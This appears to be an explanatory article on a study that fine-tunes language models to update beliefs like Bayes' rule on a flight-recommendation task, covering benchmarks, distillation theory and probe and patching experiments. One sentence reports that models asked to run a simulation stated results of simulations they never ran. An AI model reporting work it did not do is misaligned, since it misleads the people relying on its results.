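# Bayesian teaching of language models: the study by Linlu Qiu, Yoon Kim and colleagues

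## How the study tests belief updating, and how models did without training

Bayesian teaching is a method of training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to revise their guesses about a person as evidence comes in. The standard for those revisions is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives how much each new observation should change the odds of each possibility. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) first tested how close models come to that standard without this training. The models recommended flights to a user whose tastes they could learn only from the user's earlier choices. They did not come close to the standard, and most did about as well after one round of feedback as after five. The weakest stayed a few points above random guessing, though fine-tuning (further training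 on a small, purpose-made set of examples) later improved them a good deal.

Six people wrote the study: Linlu Qiu, Fei Sha, Kelsey Allen, Yoon Kim, Tal Linzen and Sjoerd van Steenkiste. Van Steenkiste conceived the project's direction, Qiu ran the experiments and analysis, and both led the work with Sha and Linzen. Kim and Allen gave input on the experiments and helped with the writing, according to the author-contributions note. The group posted the study on arXiv as a preprint on March 21, 2025, and revised it on October 7, 2025 and January 15, 2026. *Nature Communications* published it in 2026. A precursor by the same six people appeared at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024.

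### The flight task

A simulated user and an assistant go through five rounds. In each round, both see three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one, and the user then reveals whether the recommendation was right and which flight they chose. The user's preferences are hidden from the assistant but stay fixed, so each choice gives more evidence about them.

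That hidden thing is the user's reward function, a list of four weights, one per feature. Each weight comes from the set {−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1}. A weight of −1 on price means a strong liking for cheap flights, 0 means indifference, and 1 means a strong liking for expensive ones. The features run on a scale from 0 to 1, with eleven possible values each (three for the number of stops). To score a flight, the user multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

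$$r(o;\theta)=\theta^{T}\phi(o)$$

Here $\phi(o)$ is the list of the flight's four feature values and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The user picks the flight with the highest score and breaks ties at random. Each of the four weights can take five values, which gives $5^4 = 625$ reward functions. Qiu and colleagues dropped the user who is indifferent to all four features, leaving 624 simulated users.

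The language model receives ordinary text ("duration: 4 hr 24 min"), with none of this arithmetic, and a request to figure out the user's preferences and use its best judgment. To measure what it has learned after a given round, Qiu and colleagues test it on 100 new option sets, without feedback, in separate branches that never enter the main conversation. Accuracy is the share of recommendations that match the user's choice, and final-round accuracy is that share after the fifth round. Because the option sets are new, a model must have learned something about the user to score well, and can't rely on remembering which flight won earlier.

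Lin, Fried and colleagues had already treated flight preferences as a list of weights in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where an agent inferred the weights from what users said when they asked for a flight. In Qiu and colleagues' task, users only choose flights and don't describe their preferences.

### The Bayesian Assistant

With so few possible users, a short program can do the inference exactly. The Bayesian Assistant keeps a probability for each of the 624 reward functions. Its prior, the set of probabilities it holds before any evidence, is uniform, so every reward function starts at 1/624. After each round it computes a posterior, the probabilities that take the user's choice into account, and this posterior serves as the prior for the next round:

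$$q_{i+1}(\theta)=\frac{p(o^*_{i+1}\mid\theta,\mathcal{O}_{i+1})\;q_i(\theta)}{p(o^*_{i+1}\mid\mathcal{O}_{i+1})}$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{O}_{i+1}$ is the option set, $o^*_{i+1}$ is the flight the user chose from it, and $q_i(\theta)$ is the probability of reward function $\theta$ before the choice. The first factor in the numerator is the likelihood, the probability of the choice if $\theta$ were the user's true reward function. Simulated users never act against their preferences, so the likelihood is 1 if $\theta$ ranks the chosen flight highest and 0 otherwise. The denominator rescales the updated probabilities so that they add up to 1.

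In practice, the Assistant rules out every reward function that conflicts with the choice and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. To make a recommendation, it averages the weights of the remaining functions (the posterior mean), scores the flights with that average, and picks the highest-scoring one.

A reduced version with two features, duration and price, and three possible weights for each, −1, 0 and 1, is small enough to write out in full. It has eight possible users, again leaving out the indifferent one. Suppose the first option set has flight A with duration 0.2 and price 0.9, flight B with duration 0.8 and price 0.2, and flight C with 0.6 for both.

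| Weights (duration, price) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | C |
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | B |
| (1, −1) | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | B |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A |
| (0, −1) | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 | B |
| (−1, 1) | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | A |
| (−1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | A |
| (−1, −1) | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.2 | B |

The user picks B, the long, cheap flight. That leaves four possible users, (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −1), each now with probability 1/4. Their average is (0.25, −0.75), so the user probably likes low prices and perhaps leans slightly toward long flights. The next options are X (0.3, 0.0), Y (1.0, 0.5) and Z (0.0, 0.1). With the average weights, X scores 0.075, Y −0.125 and Z −0.075, so the Assistant recommends X.

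The Assistant's recommendation of X may well be wrong. Of the four remaining users, only (0, −1) would choose X, while (1, 0) and (1, −1) would both choose Y. The flight with the best average score therefore need not be the likeliest choice, which is one reason to be cautious about treating the Assistant as an upper limit. If the user does choose Y, the recommendation was still a sensible guess given the evidence, and the Assistant can now rule out two of the four candidates, which moves its average to (1, −0.5).

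### How the original models scored

Qiu and colleagues ran the task on models from several companies, without any extra training. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

| Who recommends | Accuracy after round 1 | Final-round accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 51% |
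| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (OpenAI) | 40% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 37% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |

Even the Assistant picks the wrong flight about one time in five at the end, because five choices often fit several reward functions. But its accuracy rises 23 points between the first round and the last, while Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B don't improve. Llama 3 70B is the exception among the models. It gains 13 points, so it evidently uses some of the later feedback.

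In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a plain-language account of the work, Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) say that the models relied instead on assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. The evidence for this is better for some models than for others. Asked about the user's tastes before any interaction, Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B mostly answered "no preference", apart from a moderate liking for fewer stops. Still, Gemma was less accurate for users whose weights lay far from its stated starting point, which suggests that its answers depended heavily on its initial assumptions. In one conversation that Qiu and colleagues traced round by round, Gemma kept assigning high probability to reward functions that the user's choices had already contradicted. Giving Gemma option sets chosen to be especially revealing did not help,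 although the Assistant became almost perfect with such sets.

The human figures come from 720 people recruited online, who played the assistant for 48 of the 624 simulated users, with 15 people assigned to each user. They improved by 8 points, more than any model in the table except Llama 3 70B, but still ended far below the Assistant. The comparison with the models is loose because human accuracy was measured on the option sets shown during the conversation, whereas the models answered 100 new ones after each round. People also seem to have used shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues describe a tendency to choose the cheapest flight, and it was the most popular human answer in two of the three example rounds they print, all from one user.

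Qiu and colleagues tested whether the set-up was preventing Gemma 2 9B from doing the task, but none of their three changes raised its final-round accuracy much above the usual 37%. Prompting it to think step by step gave 39%. Replacing the descriptions with the numbers the Assistant receives gave 36%, so the problem was not in reading times and prices. Extending the conversation to 30 rounds left accuracy at 37%, which counts against the idea that Gemma learns like the Assistant but more slowly.

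In the most telling check, Qiu and colleagues put the Assistant's posterior into the prompt, in words, so that Gemma only had to apply it. Its accuracy was 38%. They also asked Gemma to rate how much the user liked each feature, from 1 to 5, and fed those ratings into the Assistant's decision rule. The resulting recommendations were right 62% of the time, up from 48% without the Assistant's help. So Gemma could report much of what it had been told about the user and still fail to choose a flight accordingly. It was poor both at working out preferences and at the separate skill of acting on them.

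Two of the stronger models showed the same gap, but smaller. Recommendations derived from Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings were right 57% of the time, compared with 51% for its direct picks. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the figures were 50% and 42%. The prompting checks cover only Gemma 2 9B, one of the weakest models in the comparison, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might get better results.

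### Newer models

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. None is a reasoning model, the now-dominant kind that is trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. Newer tests are needed to show whether the best current models still score poorly, and even a recently published paper may have tested old models.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, for instance, published in the middle of 2026 but tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the same generation as in the flight study. Their simplest task is a coin of unknown bias. The model sees up to 100 flips, one at a time, and after each gives a probability that the next will be heads. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives a simple answer after $t$ flips with $n_h$ heads:

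$$\frac{1+n_h}{2+t}$$

After three heads in four flips, the estimate should be 4/6, or about 67%. The smaller models adjusted too little and stayed near 50%. Larger models distinguished the coins more clearly but often overshot, moving toward 0% or 100% when the evidence supported a moderate estimate. In a second task, the models saw 50 film ratings by an unknown user, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of one more film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve. Gemma had shown much the same gap between inferring information and using it, and here the gap appeared in a different task and in models of up to 70B parameters.

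Size does seem to help with the updating itself. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five model families, larger and more capable models update their probabilities more closely in line with the theorem. The 20-point gap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on the flight task fits that pattern. So do results from a different benchmark, also called BayesBench, in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025). There, capable models estimating magnitudes from noisy cues adapted in ways consistent with Bayes' rule.

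The best evidence on recent models comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which tested several models with their reasoning mode off and then on. One task was twenty questions, with animals. The other, ProteinWorld, was set in an invented laboratory, where the model had to use the results of up to six experiments to identify a protein as one of eight made-up classes, and state a probability for each class. With reasoning off, even Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, both released in 2026, updated badly. By the end, every model with reasoning off put over 30 percentage points less probability on the true answer than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

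With reasoning on, the models' probabilities in the simple version of ProteinWorld were almost identical to the exact ones, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's performance throughout. In twenty questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. Reasoning alone was not enough for a harder version of ProteinWorld, whose probabilities have no simple formula and require numerical simulation. Models identified the need for a simulation but then reported results of simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

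Asking Gemma 2 9B, an older model, to think step by step added only two points, but that result is no guide to what a model trained to reason can do. ProteinWorld is easier than the flight task in one respect, though, because its prompt states the prior and every probability the model needs. The model only has to set up Bayes' rule and calculate correctly. In the flight task, the model must first supply the framework itself, by guessing that the user weighs features against each other in some consistent way.

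No one seems to have published a run of the original flight task on a current reasoning model. In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, a team that includes Qiu and Linzen, returned to the task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, but they used the same three small models that the first study had fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 2 9B was again near chance, measured this time by how often it agreed with the Assistant. The Assistant again reached 81% in the fifth round.

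Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing newer models when they adapted the task in *Value of Information*, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their flights have eight features, and the model reads a history of five choices and may question the user before it recommends a flight. Its score is the value of that flight to the user minus a penalty for each question, so the results aren't comparable with the accuracy figures above. Judging by the ProteinWorld results, a reasoning model would probably beat Gemma 2 9B's 37% comfortably. One that can run code could quickly check all 624 reward functions, provided it first tried scoring flights by weights.

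## Why a Bayesian program's guesses taught more than the right answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the weakest models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, separately on the right answers and on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are often wrong. The guesses worked better for all three models. Gemma's final-round accuracy was 76% after training on the guesses and 61% after training on the right answers. The most likely reason is that the right answers depend partly on information the model doesn't have, which makes them a noisy signal to learn from. The experiments so far are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

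### The two teachers

Both methods use complete five-round conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. In oracle teaching, the assistant knows the user's reward function and always recommends the flight the user will choose. In Bayesian teaching, the Bayesian Assistant makes recommendations knowing only what the user has chosen so far.

In one of the study's sample rounds, Flight 1 leaves at 2:00 PM, takes two and a half hours with one stop, and costs $370. Flight 2 leaves at 10:00 PM, takes almost four and a half hours without a stop, and costs $730. Flight 3 takes 16 hours and costs $900. The user prefers Flight 2. In an oracle text, the assistant recommends Flight 2 and the user confirms that this is correct. In a Bayesian text, the assistant may recommend Flight 1, and the user answers that this is incorrect and that they prefer Flight 2. Both texts include the user's preferred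 flight, so they contain the same evidence about the user and differ only in the recommendation that the model learns to produce.

The two kinds of text differ in roughly two out of five recommendations, mostly in the early rounds. In the first round, the Assistant has only its uniform prior, which gives every feature an average weight of zero, so all three flights tie and its pick is arbitrary.

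Cognitive scientists use the term "Bayesian teaching" differently, to mean choosing examples that will shift a learner's beliefs in the right direction. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* studies a task of this kind. The teacher sees the route a learner took through a network of rewards, and reveals one connection that should help the learner plan a better route. An ideal Bayesian teacher works out which connections the learner doesn't know about. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the flights are random rather than selected to suit the learner, and the model copies the Assistant's recommendations.

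The method is a form of distillation, in which a student system learns to imitate a teacher system. The teacher is usually a large neural network and the student a smaller one, but here the teacher is a short program and the student is a language model with billions of parameters.

Yoon Kim had found a similar effect in earlier work on distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's output. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), a large model translated every sentence in the training set, and a small model learned from those translations instead of the human ones. The small model scored higher this way, even though the large model was fallible and the test, BLEU, measured overlap with human translations. For English to German, it scored 18.9, compared with 14.7 when trained on human translations. A more thorough search for the best translation narrowed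 the gap to 19.0 against 17.6.

### Training and results

Qiu and colleagues generated ten conversations for each of the 624 simulated users, or 6,240 in total. Each model trained on them once in batches of 128, which works out to about 49 updates, each of which could change all of the model's weights. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, covered only the assistant's replies, not the user's messages. Training took about an hour per model on four H100 chips, and the researchers repeated it three times for each model and method.

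| Model | Original, final round | Oracle-taught, after round 1 | Oracle-taught, final round | Bayes-taught, after round 1 | Bayes-taught, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 50% | 61% | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 48% | 62% | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 43% | 53% | 55% | 68% |

Training on the right answers gave each model more than half of the improvement it got from Bayesian teaching. Bayesian teaching raised scores 13 to 15 points higher than the right answers did, and its results varied less from one training run to the next. After one round of feedback, the Bayes-taught Gemma and Llama were within a point of the Assistant's 58%. They fell behind in later rounds and finished five or six points short of its 81%.

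Tsvilodub and colleagues report that Bayes-taught Gemma also agreed with the Assistant more often than oracle-taught Gemma did, 84% of the time versus 69%. But this measure favors Bayes-taught Gemma, which was trained on the Assistant's recommendations, so accuracy is the fairer comparison.

The same 624 user types appear in the training conversations and the test, and only the option sets are new. With 3,993 possible flights there are about 10 billion possible sets of three, so a model can't do well by remembering sets it has seen. But it could have learned to sort users into familiar types, so the flight results don't show that a trained model can work out a combination of tastes it has never seen. Leaving some reward functions out of the training data would have been an easy way to test this. The overlap doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of trained model, since both had seen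 every type. The tests on other tasks are a better guide to how general the skill is.

Qiu and colleagues also tried several variants of Bayesian teaching on Gemma:

- **Preference optimization.** The model learns to rate the Assistant's recommendation above a randomly chosen alternative. Final-round accuracy was 66%, ten points below the standard method, though Qiu and colleagues call the two comparable.
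- **Low-rank updates.** This cheaper technique (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It reached 70%.
- **Preferences only.** Here the training text gives the single reward function that the Assistant considers most probable, and no recommendations. Gemma's direct picks were right only 55% of the time. When the Assistant's decision rule chose flights from Gemma's stated beliefs, 79% were right.
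- **Recommendations and preferences together.** This gave the best direct result, 78%.

After preferences-only training, Gemma, like the untrained models, could describe the user well and still choose the wrong flight. It evidently needed practice at recommending flights to do it well.

### Two explanations that fell short

Qiu and colleagues considered two less interesting reasons why the Assistant's guesses might help, and tested both on Gemma.

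Qiu and colleagues tested whether wrong answers of any kind make training more robust, since occasional errors can stop a model from fitting its examples too closely. They replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with a random wrong flight, roughly matching the Assistant's own error rate. Final-round accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for ordinary oracle teaching, so random errors clearly do harm. But the control spread its errors evenly over the five rounds, while the Assistant's are concentrated at the start, so it can't separate the benefit of making sensible mistakes from the benefit of making them early.

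The other possibility was that the Assistant passes on a correct prior. Its uniform prior matches the test, where every type of user is equally common. Qiu and colleagues therefore retrained Gemma with two Assistants that started from wrong assumptions. One used the original Gemma's stated expectations about users, and the other used the reverse of those expectations. Final-round accuracy was 71% with the first and 66% with the second, compared with 76% with the uniform prior.

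Qiu and colleagues conclude that the correct prior can't fully explain the improvement, since even the 66% reached with the worst prior is far above the original Gemma's 37%. Both versions also score higher than oracle teaching's 61%, a stricter comparison. But the margin over oracle teaching shrinks from 15 points to 5 with the worst prior, so a good prior accounts for a fair amount of that advantage.

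Qiu and colleagues tentatively conclude from these two controls that the benefit comes from the Assistant's "probabilistically optimal predictions". The controls rule out some other explanations, but they don't explain why a model should learn more from optimal predictions than from the right answers.

### Right answers as a noisy signal

In the earlier two-feature example, four users are still possible after the first choice. Two would pick Y next, one would pick X and one would pick Z. An oracle text with this history therefore gives Y as the answer half the time, and X and Z a quarter of the time each. The answer depends on weights that don't appear in the conversation. Given the same history, the Assistant always answers X.

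So the oracle's answers are partly unpredictable, but it doesn't follow that they must teach less. Let $h$ be everything visible before a recommendation, $p(o\mid h)$ the probability that the user will choose flight $o$ given that history, and $m(o\mid h)$ the probability that the model gives to recommending it. The assistant's replies are identical except for the flight number, so that number is nearly all there is to learn. Averaged over all the users who fit the history, the loss in oracle teaching is

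$$-\sum_{o} p(o\mid h)\,\log m(o\mid h)$$

This is smallest when $m$ equals $p$. A Bayesian would compute the same $p$ by averaging the chance of each choice over the reward functions that remain possible. So with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, oracle teaching would also produce a Bayesian.

Oracle teaching might even produce the more accurate model. In the example, a model that learned perfectly from the oracle would recommend Y and be right half the time, while a perfect copy of the Assistant would recommend X and be right a quarter of the time. Bayesian teaching can't have the advantage in the long run, so its advantage must come from some limit on training.

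A similar problem occurs in imitation learning. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes how copying an expert can fail when the expert sees things that the imitator doesn't. According to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the imitator learns the expert's behavior averaged over the information it can't see, as in the formula above.

In that paper's example, a goal lies at one end of a corridor and only the teacher can see which end. The student learns to step left or right at random, when it would do better to walk to one end and look. But the student in that example has to act to find anything out. In the flight task, the user reveals the preferred flight whatever the assistant recommends, so averaging does no such damage. The paper's experiments are still suggestive, because students learned best from teachers whose view of the situation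 was closest to their own, and the Assistant has exactly the same information as the language model.

Statistical work on distillation gives a more direct reason to expect trouble from the oracle. Menon and colleagues showed in 2021 that training on the true probabilities of each answer gives a less variable estimate of the loss than training on one observed answer at a time. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from a standard identity. If $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $y$ its answer,

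$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell(h,y)]=\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{E}[\ell\mid h]\big)+\mathrm{E}_h\big(\mathrm{Var}[\ell\mid h]\big)$$

The first term comes from differences between histories, and the second from chance in which answer is drawn for a given history. Training on probabilities instead of drawn answers removes the second term. That term should matter a good deal in the flight data, because there are billions of possible option sets and a history practically never occurs twice. Each history therefore comes with only one draw from $p$, and the chance variation can only average out across similar histories.

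The result needs some adjusting to apply to Bayesian teaching, because the Assistant passes on only a single choice, not its probabilities. The history determines that choice, except in ties, so the second term still vanishes. Using a single choice introduces a bias, though, since it can differ from the most likely one, as X does in the example. Accepting that bias to remove the second term looks worthwhile when data are scarce and less so as they grow. This also fits a point that *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) draws from Menon and colleagues, that the best teacher isn't necessarily the most accurate one, which here is the oracle.

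Less variance doesn't automatically make a student more accurate, and *Transformed Teacher Matching* notes that the 2021 analysis didn't explain how one leads to the other. The training process may be part of the explanation. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that students learned less erratically and became more accurate when their teachers' probabilities were closer to the true ones. Its "Bayesian teachers" are neural networks that represent uncertainty about their own weights. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) also examines training step by step, whereas most earlier theory dealt with the finished student. Gemma's training had only about 49 updates, which left little time for noise to cancel out.

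The best evidence that noise mattered comes from a control that Qiu and colleagues ran. They replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, which changes the probability of each answer from $p$ to $0.2+0.4p$. In the example, Y falls from 50% to 40%, while X and Z each rise from 25% to 30%. This never changes the ranking of the flights, so with unlimited data the model would make the same recommendations as before, but Gemma lost 16 points. Training on this scale was evidently very sensitive to noisy answers, and ordinary oracle answers are noisy too.

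Oracle-taught Gemma's confidence also suggests it was some way from the ideal. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that it gave its preferred flight an average probability of 72%. A model that had learned $p$ would be right about 72% of the time, but Gemma was right 61% of the time in Qiu and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different test sets.

However, Qiu and colleagues report in the first study that fine-tuning on more examples brought no significant improvement. If that was true of oracle teaching, it would be evidence against the noise account, because extra conversations should help average out the noise and, with a single pass through the data, also give the model more updates. But they give no figures and don't specify which teacher they used. A modest increase in data might not have made a visible difference anyway, since doubling the data reduces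 random error of this kind by only about 30%.

The oracle is never wrong, so its texts never contain a correction, and this may also help explain why they taught less. In the test, the user responds to the model's own guesses, so an oracle-taught model keeps getting corrections, which its fine-tuning didn't include. The 40% control did include corrections and still did badly, but its added noise could have hidden any benefit.

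The Assistant's rule may also be easier to learn. It needs only four average weights, whereas the ideal response to oracle answers requires working out how many of the remaining users would choose each flight. Kim and Rush similarly suggested that a translation model trained on its teacher's single best output doesn't waste capacity on other possible translations. Consistent with this, their student model became much worse at predicting human translations word by word, even as its own translations improved.

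Two fairly easy experiments could separate these explanations. The first is to train on ten or a hundred times more conversations, which the simulator can readily produce, and see whether the oracle-taught model catches up with the Bayes-taught one. The second is to train a model on the full probabilities $p(o\mid h)$, which the Assistant could calculate by counting the remaining users who favor each flight. That would remove the noise without adding the Assistant's bias. If noise is the main problem, this model should do at least as well as the Bayes-taught one.

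## Whether the trained models hold beliefs and use them

Bayesian teaching gave Gemma 2 9B an internal estimate of the user's preferences that resembles the Bayesian Assistant's, and this estimate at least partly determines which flight Gemma recommends. The best evidence comes from the October 2026 follow-up by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who examined the inner workings of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3 8B. Qwen 2.5 7B's recommendations also improved, but there is little sign that such an estimate affects them.

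The follow-up separates four claims. A model acts as a Bayesian would if it recommends what the Assistant recommends. It represents the right beliefs if its internal state contains roughly the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. It uses those beliefs if changing them changes its recommendations accordingly. It correctly turns its beliefs into choices if it scores the flights as the Assistant does, by their average value to the users who are still possible.

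The first claim doesn't imply the others, because many beliefs lead to the same recommendation. In the earlier two-feature example, the Assistant's average weights are (0.25, −0.75) and it recommends flight X. But X is also the cheapest flight, so a model that always picks the cheapest would agree with the Assistant without learning anything about the user. A model could also hold the right beliefs but not use them to choose flights.

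### Evidence from the models' answers

In the first study, Bayes-taught models recommended the same flight as the Assistant about 80% of the time, more often than the original or oracle-taught models. Van Steenkiste and Linzen suggest that language models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference", which is a claim about how the models work internally as well as how they behave.

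Qiu and colleagues tested part of this question by asking the trained models to rate the user's tastes from 1 to 5, as they had asked the original models. They again used the Assistant's decision rule to pick flights based on those ratings. The table shows how often those flights were the user's choice and how often they matched the flights the model picked directly.

| Model | Accuracy from ratings: original | Oracle-taught | Bayes-taught | Match with direct picks: original | Oracle-taught | Bayes-taught |
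|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 48% | 64% | 72% | 46% | 76% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 66% | 72% | 32% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34% | 36% | 36% | 21% | 36% | 35% |

Neither training method included any statement of the user's preferences, so the better ratings from Gemma and Llama suggest that practice at recommending flights also taught them to infer what the user likes. Qwen's ratings stayed close to useless, even though Bayesian teaching greatly improved its direct recommendations. Either Qwen chooses flights without estimating the user's preferences, or it estimates them but can't report them when asked.

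A Bayesian should also learn more from some choices than from others. Qiu and colleagues measured how revealing an option set is by the rise in the log probability of the user's true reward function, $\theta^*$:

$$g=\log q(\theta^*\mid\mathcal{O},o^*)-\log q(\theta^*)$$

In the two-feature example, the first choice halves the number of possible users. The true user's probability doubles, and $g$ is log 2, or about 0.69.

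More revealing option sets, which hadn't helped the original Gemma, helped both trained versions up to a point. Bayes-taught Gemma kept improving for longer than oracle-taught Gemma and reached a higher accuracy before leveling off. Qiu and colleagues also calculated $g$ from Gemma's own ratings, and this value rose with the Assistant's $g$ at first, but not for the most revealing sets. They conclude that even Bayes-taught Gemma only approximates Bayesian reasoning.

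The follow-up looked more closely at how the trained versions of Gemma disagree with the Assistant. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to how often Bayes-taught Gemma (84%) or oracle-taught Gemma (69%) agreed with it. This is the correct behavior, because the order of the evidence doesn't change the result of Bayes' rule. When Bayes-taught Gemma disagreed, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. Oracle-taught Gemma's mistakes followed the Assistant's ranking less closely, with 48% and 26%. Bayes-taught Gemma's uncertainty also matched the Assistant's better, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for oracle-taught Gemma.

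Both versions look far more confident than the Assistant. Bayes-taught Gemma gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74% and oracle-taught Gemma 72%, while the Assistant's figure was 46%. But the Assistant doesn't normally give flights probabilities at all, since it just picks the one with the highest score. Tsvilodub and colleagues converted its scores $s(o)$ into probabilities with a standard formula:

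$$p(o)=\frac{e^{\beta s(o)}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\beta s(o')}}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how much a difference in score affects the probabilities, and the 46% was calculated with $\beta$ set to 1. In the two-feature example, flight X scores 0.075 and the other two score −0.125 and −0.075. X's probability is then 37% when $\beta$ is 1, 50% when it is 4 and 74% when it is 10. Among whole numbers up to 10, a $\beta$ of 4 fitted the two models best.

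The gap is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. Bayes-taught Gemma's 74% is close to its 76% recommendation accuracy in the first study, though the two figures come from different test sets.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes to look for beliefs directly. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer every token (a word or piece of a word) has a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from weighted sums of these numbers. The researchers trained probes to predict the Assistant's probabilities for the five possible weights on each feature. A probe receives only the activations, not the conversation, so if it predicts well on new conversations, the activations must contain information about those probabilities.

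The measure of error was the divergence between the Assistant's probabilities $P$ and the decoded ones $\hat P$, which is 0 for a perfect match:

$$D=\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{\hat P(w)}$$

Giving all five weights equal probability would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The best probes for the beliefs after four rounds, which are the prior for the fifth, scored 0.25 on Bayes-taught Gemma and 0.40 on oracle-taught Gemma. On the original Gemma, the best probes did no better than equal probabilities. In both trained versions, the beliefs became readable in the middle layers (roughly layers 17 to 25 of 42).

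Both kinds of training therefore gave Gemma information about the user's preferences that the original model lacked. Bayesian teaching seems to have given it more. But a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.40 may partly reflect how easy the beliefs are to read.

Some models contain such information without special training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models tracked the probabilities of each process's hidden states when given long sequences from 40 artificial random processes. The original Gemma's failure therefore does not mean that models without special training fail on every task.

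Being able to read a belief from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that activations can contain leftover information that later steps never use.

A probe can also detect something that only coincides with a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes that appeared to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true. On common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein therefore argue that a belief-like internal state should be accurate and coherent, work the same way across subjects, and help determine what the model does.

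### Changing a belief and watching the recommendation

Patching tests whether a model uses a belief. Researchers overwrite some of the model's activations while it runs and check whether its output changes as expected.

To inject the belief that the user likes long flights, for example, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant held that belief most strongly. They averaged Gemma's activations over those conversations and blended the average equally with the activations of a new conversation. The edit covered eight layers and 33 tokens, starting at the user's feedback. They then gave the Assistant the same belief and worked out what it would recommend.

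The new belief changed the Assistant's recommendation in 31% to 38% of conversations, depending on the feature and direction. In those conversations, Gemma should switch to the Assistant's new choice, and in the rest it should keep its old one. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates in the two groups, so an edit with no effect scores 0.5. Bayes-taught Gemma scored 0.77, and a random edit of the same size barely changed its answers. This is good evidence that Gemma uses its beliefs about the user. In most of its failures, it kept its old choice rather than switching to the wrong flight.

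Oracle-taught Gemma scored 0.52 (0.54 in a breakdown by feature), which Tsvilodub and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't use its beliefs. That conclusion is shaky because they tuned the edit only on Bayes-taught Gemma, whose score depended heavily on the settings. It scored only 0.55 when the edit covered one layer and four tokens, and at most 0.59 with another common injection method. Someone who tried only those edits might have concluded that Bayes-taught Gemma doesn't use its beliefs either. Oracle-taught Gemma may use its beliefs at other layers or tokens.

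Even in Bayes-taught Gemma, injecting a belief into the upper layers had no effect, although probes could still read the belief there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same mismatch in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the final layer, but patching that layer no longer changed the answer. Patching the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes could read little of the count there.

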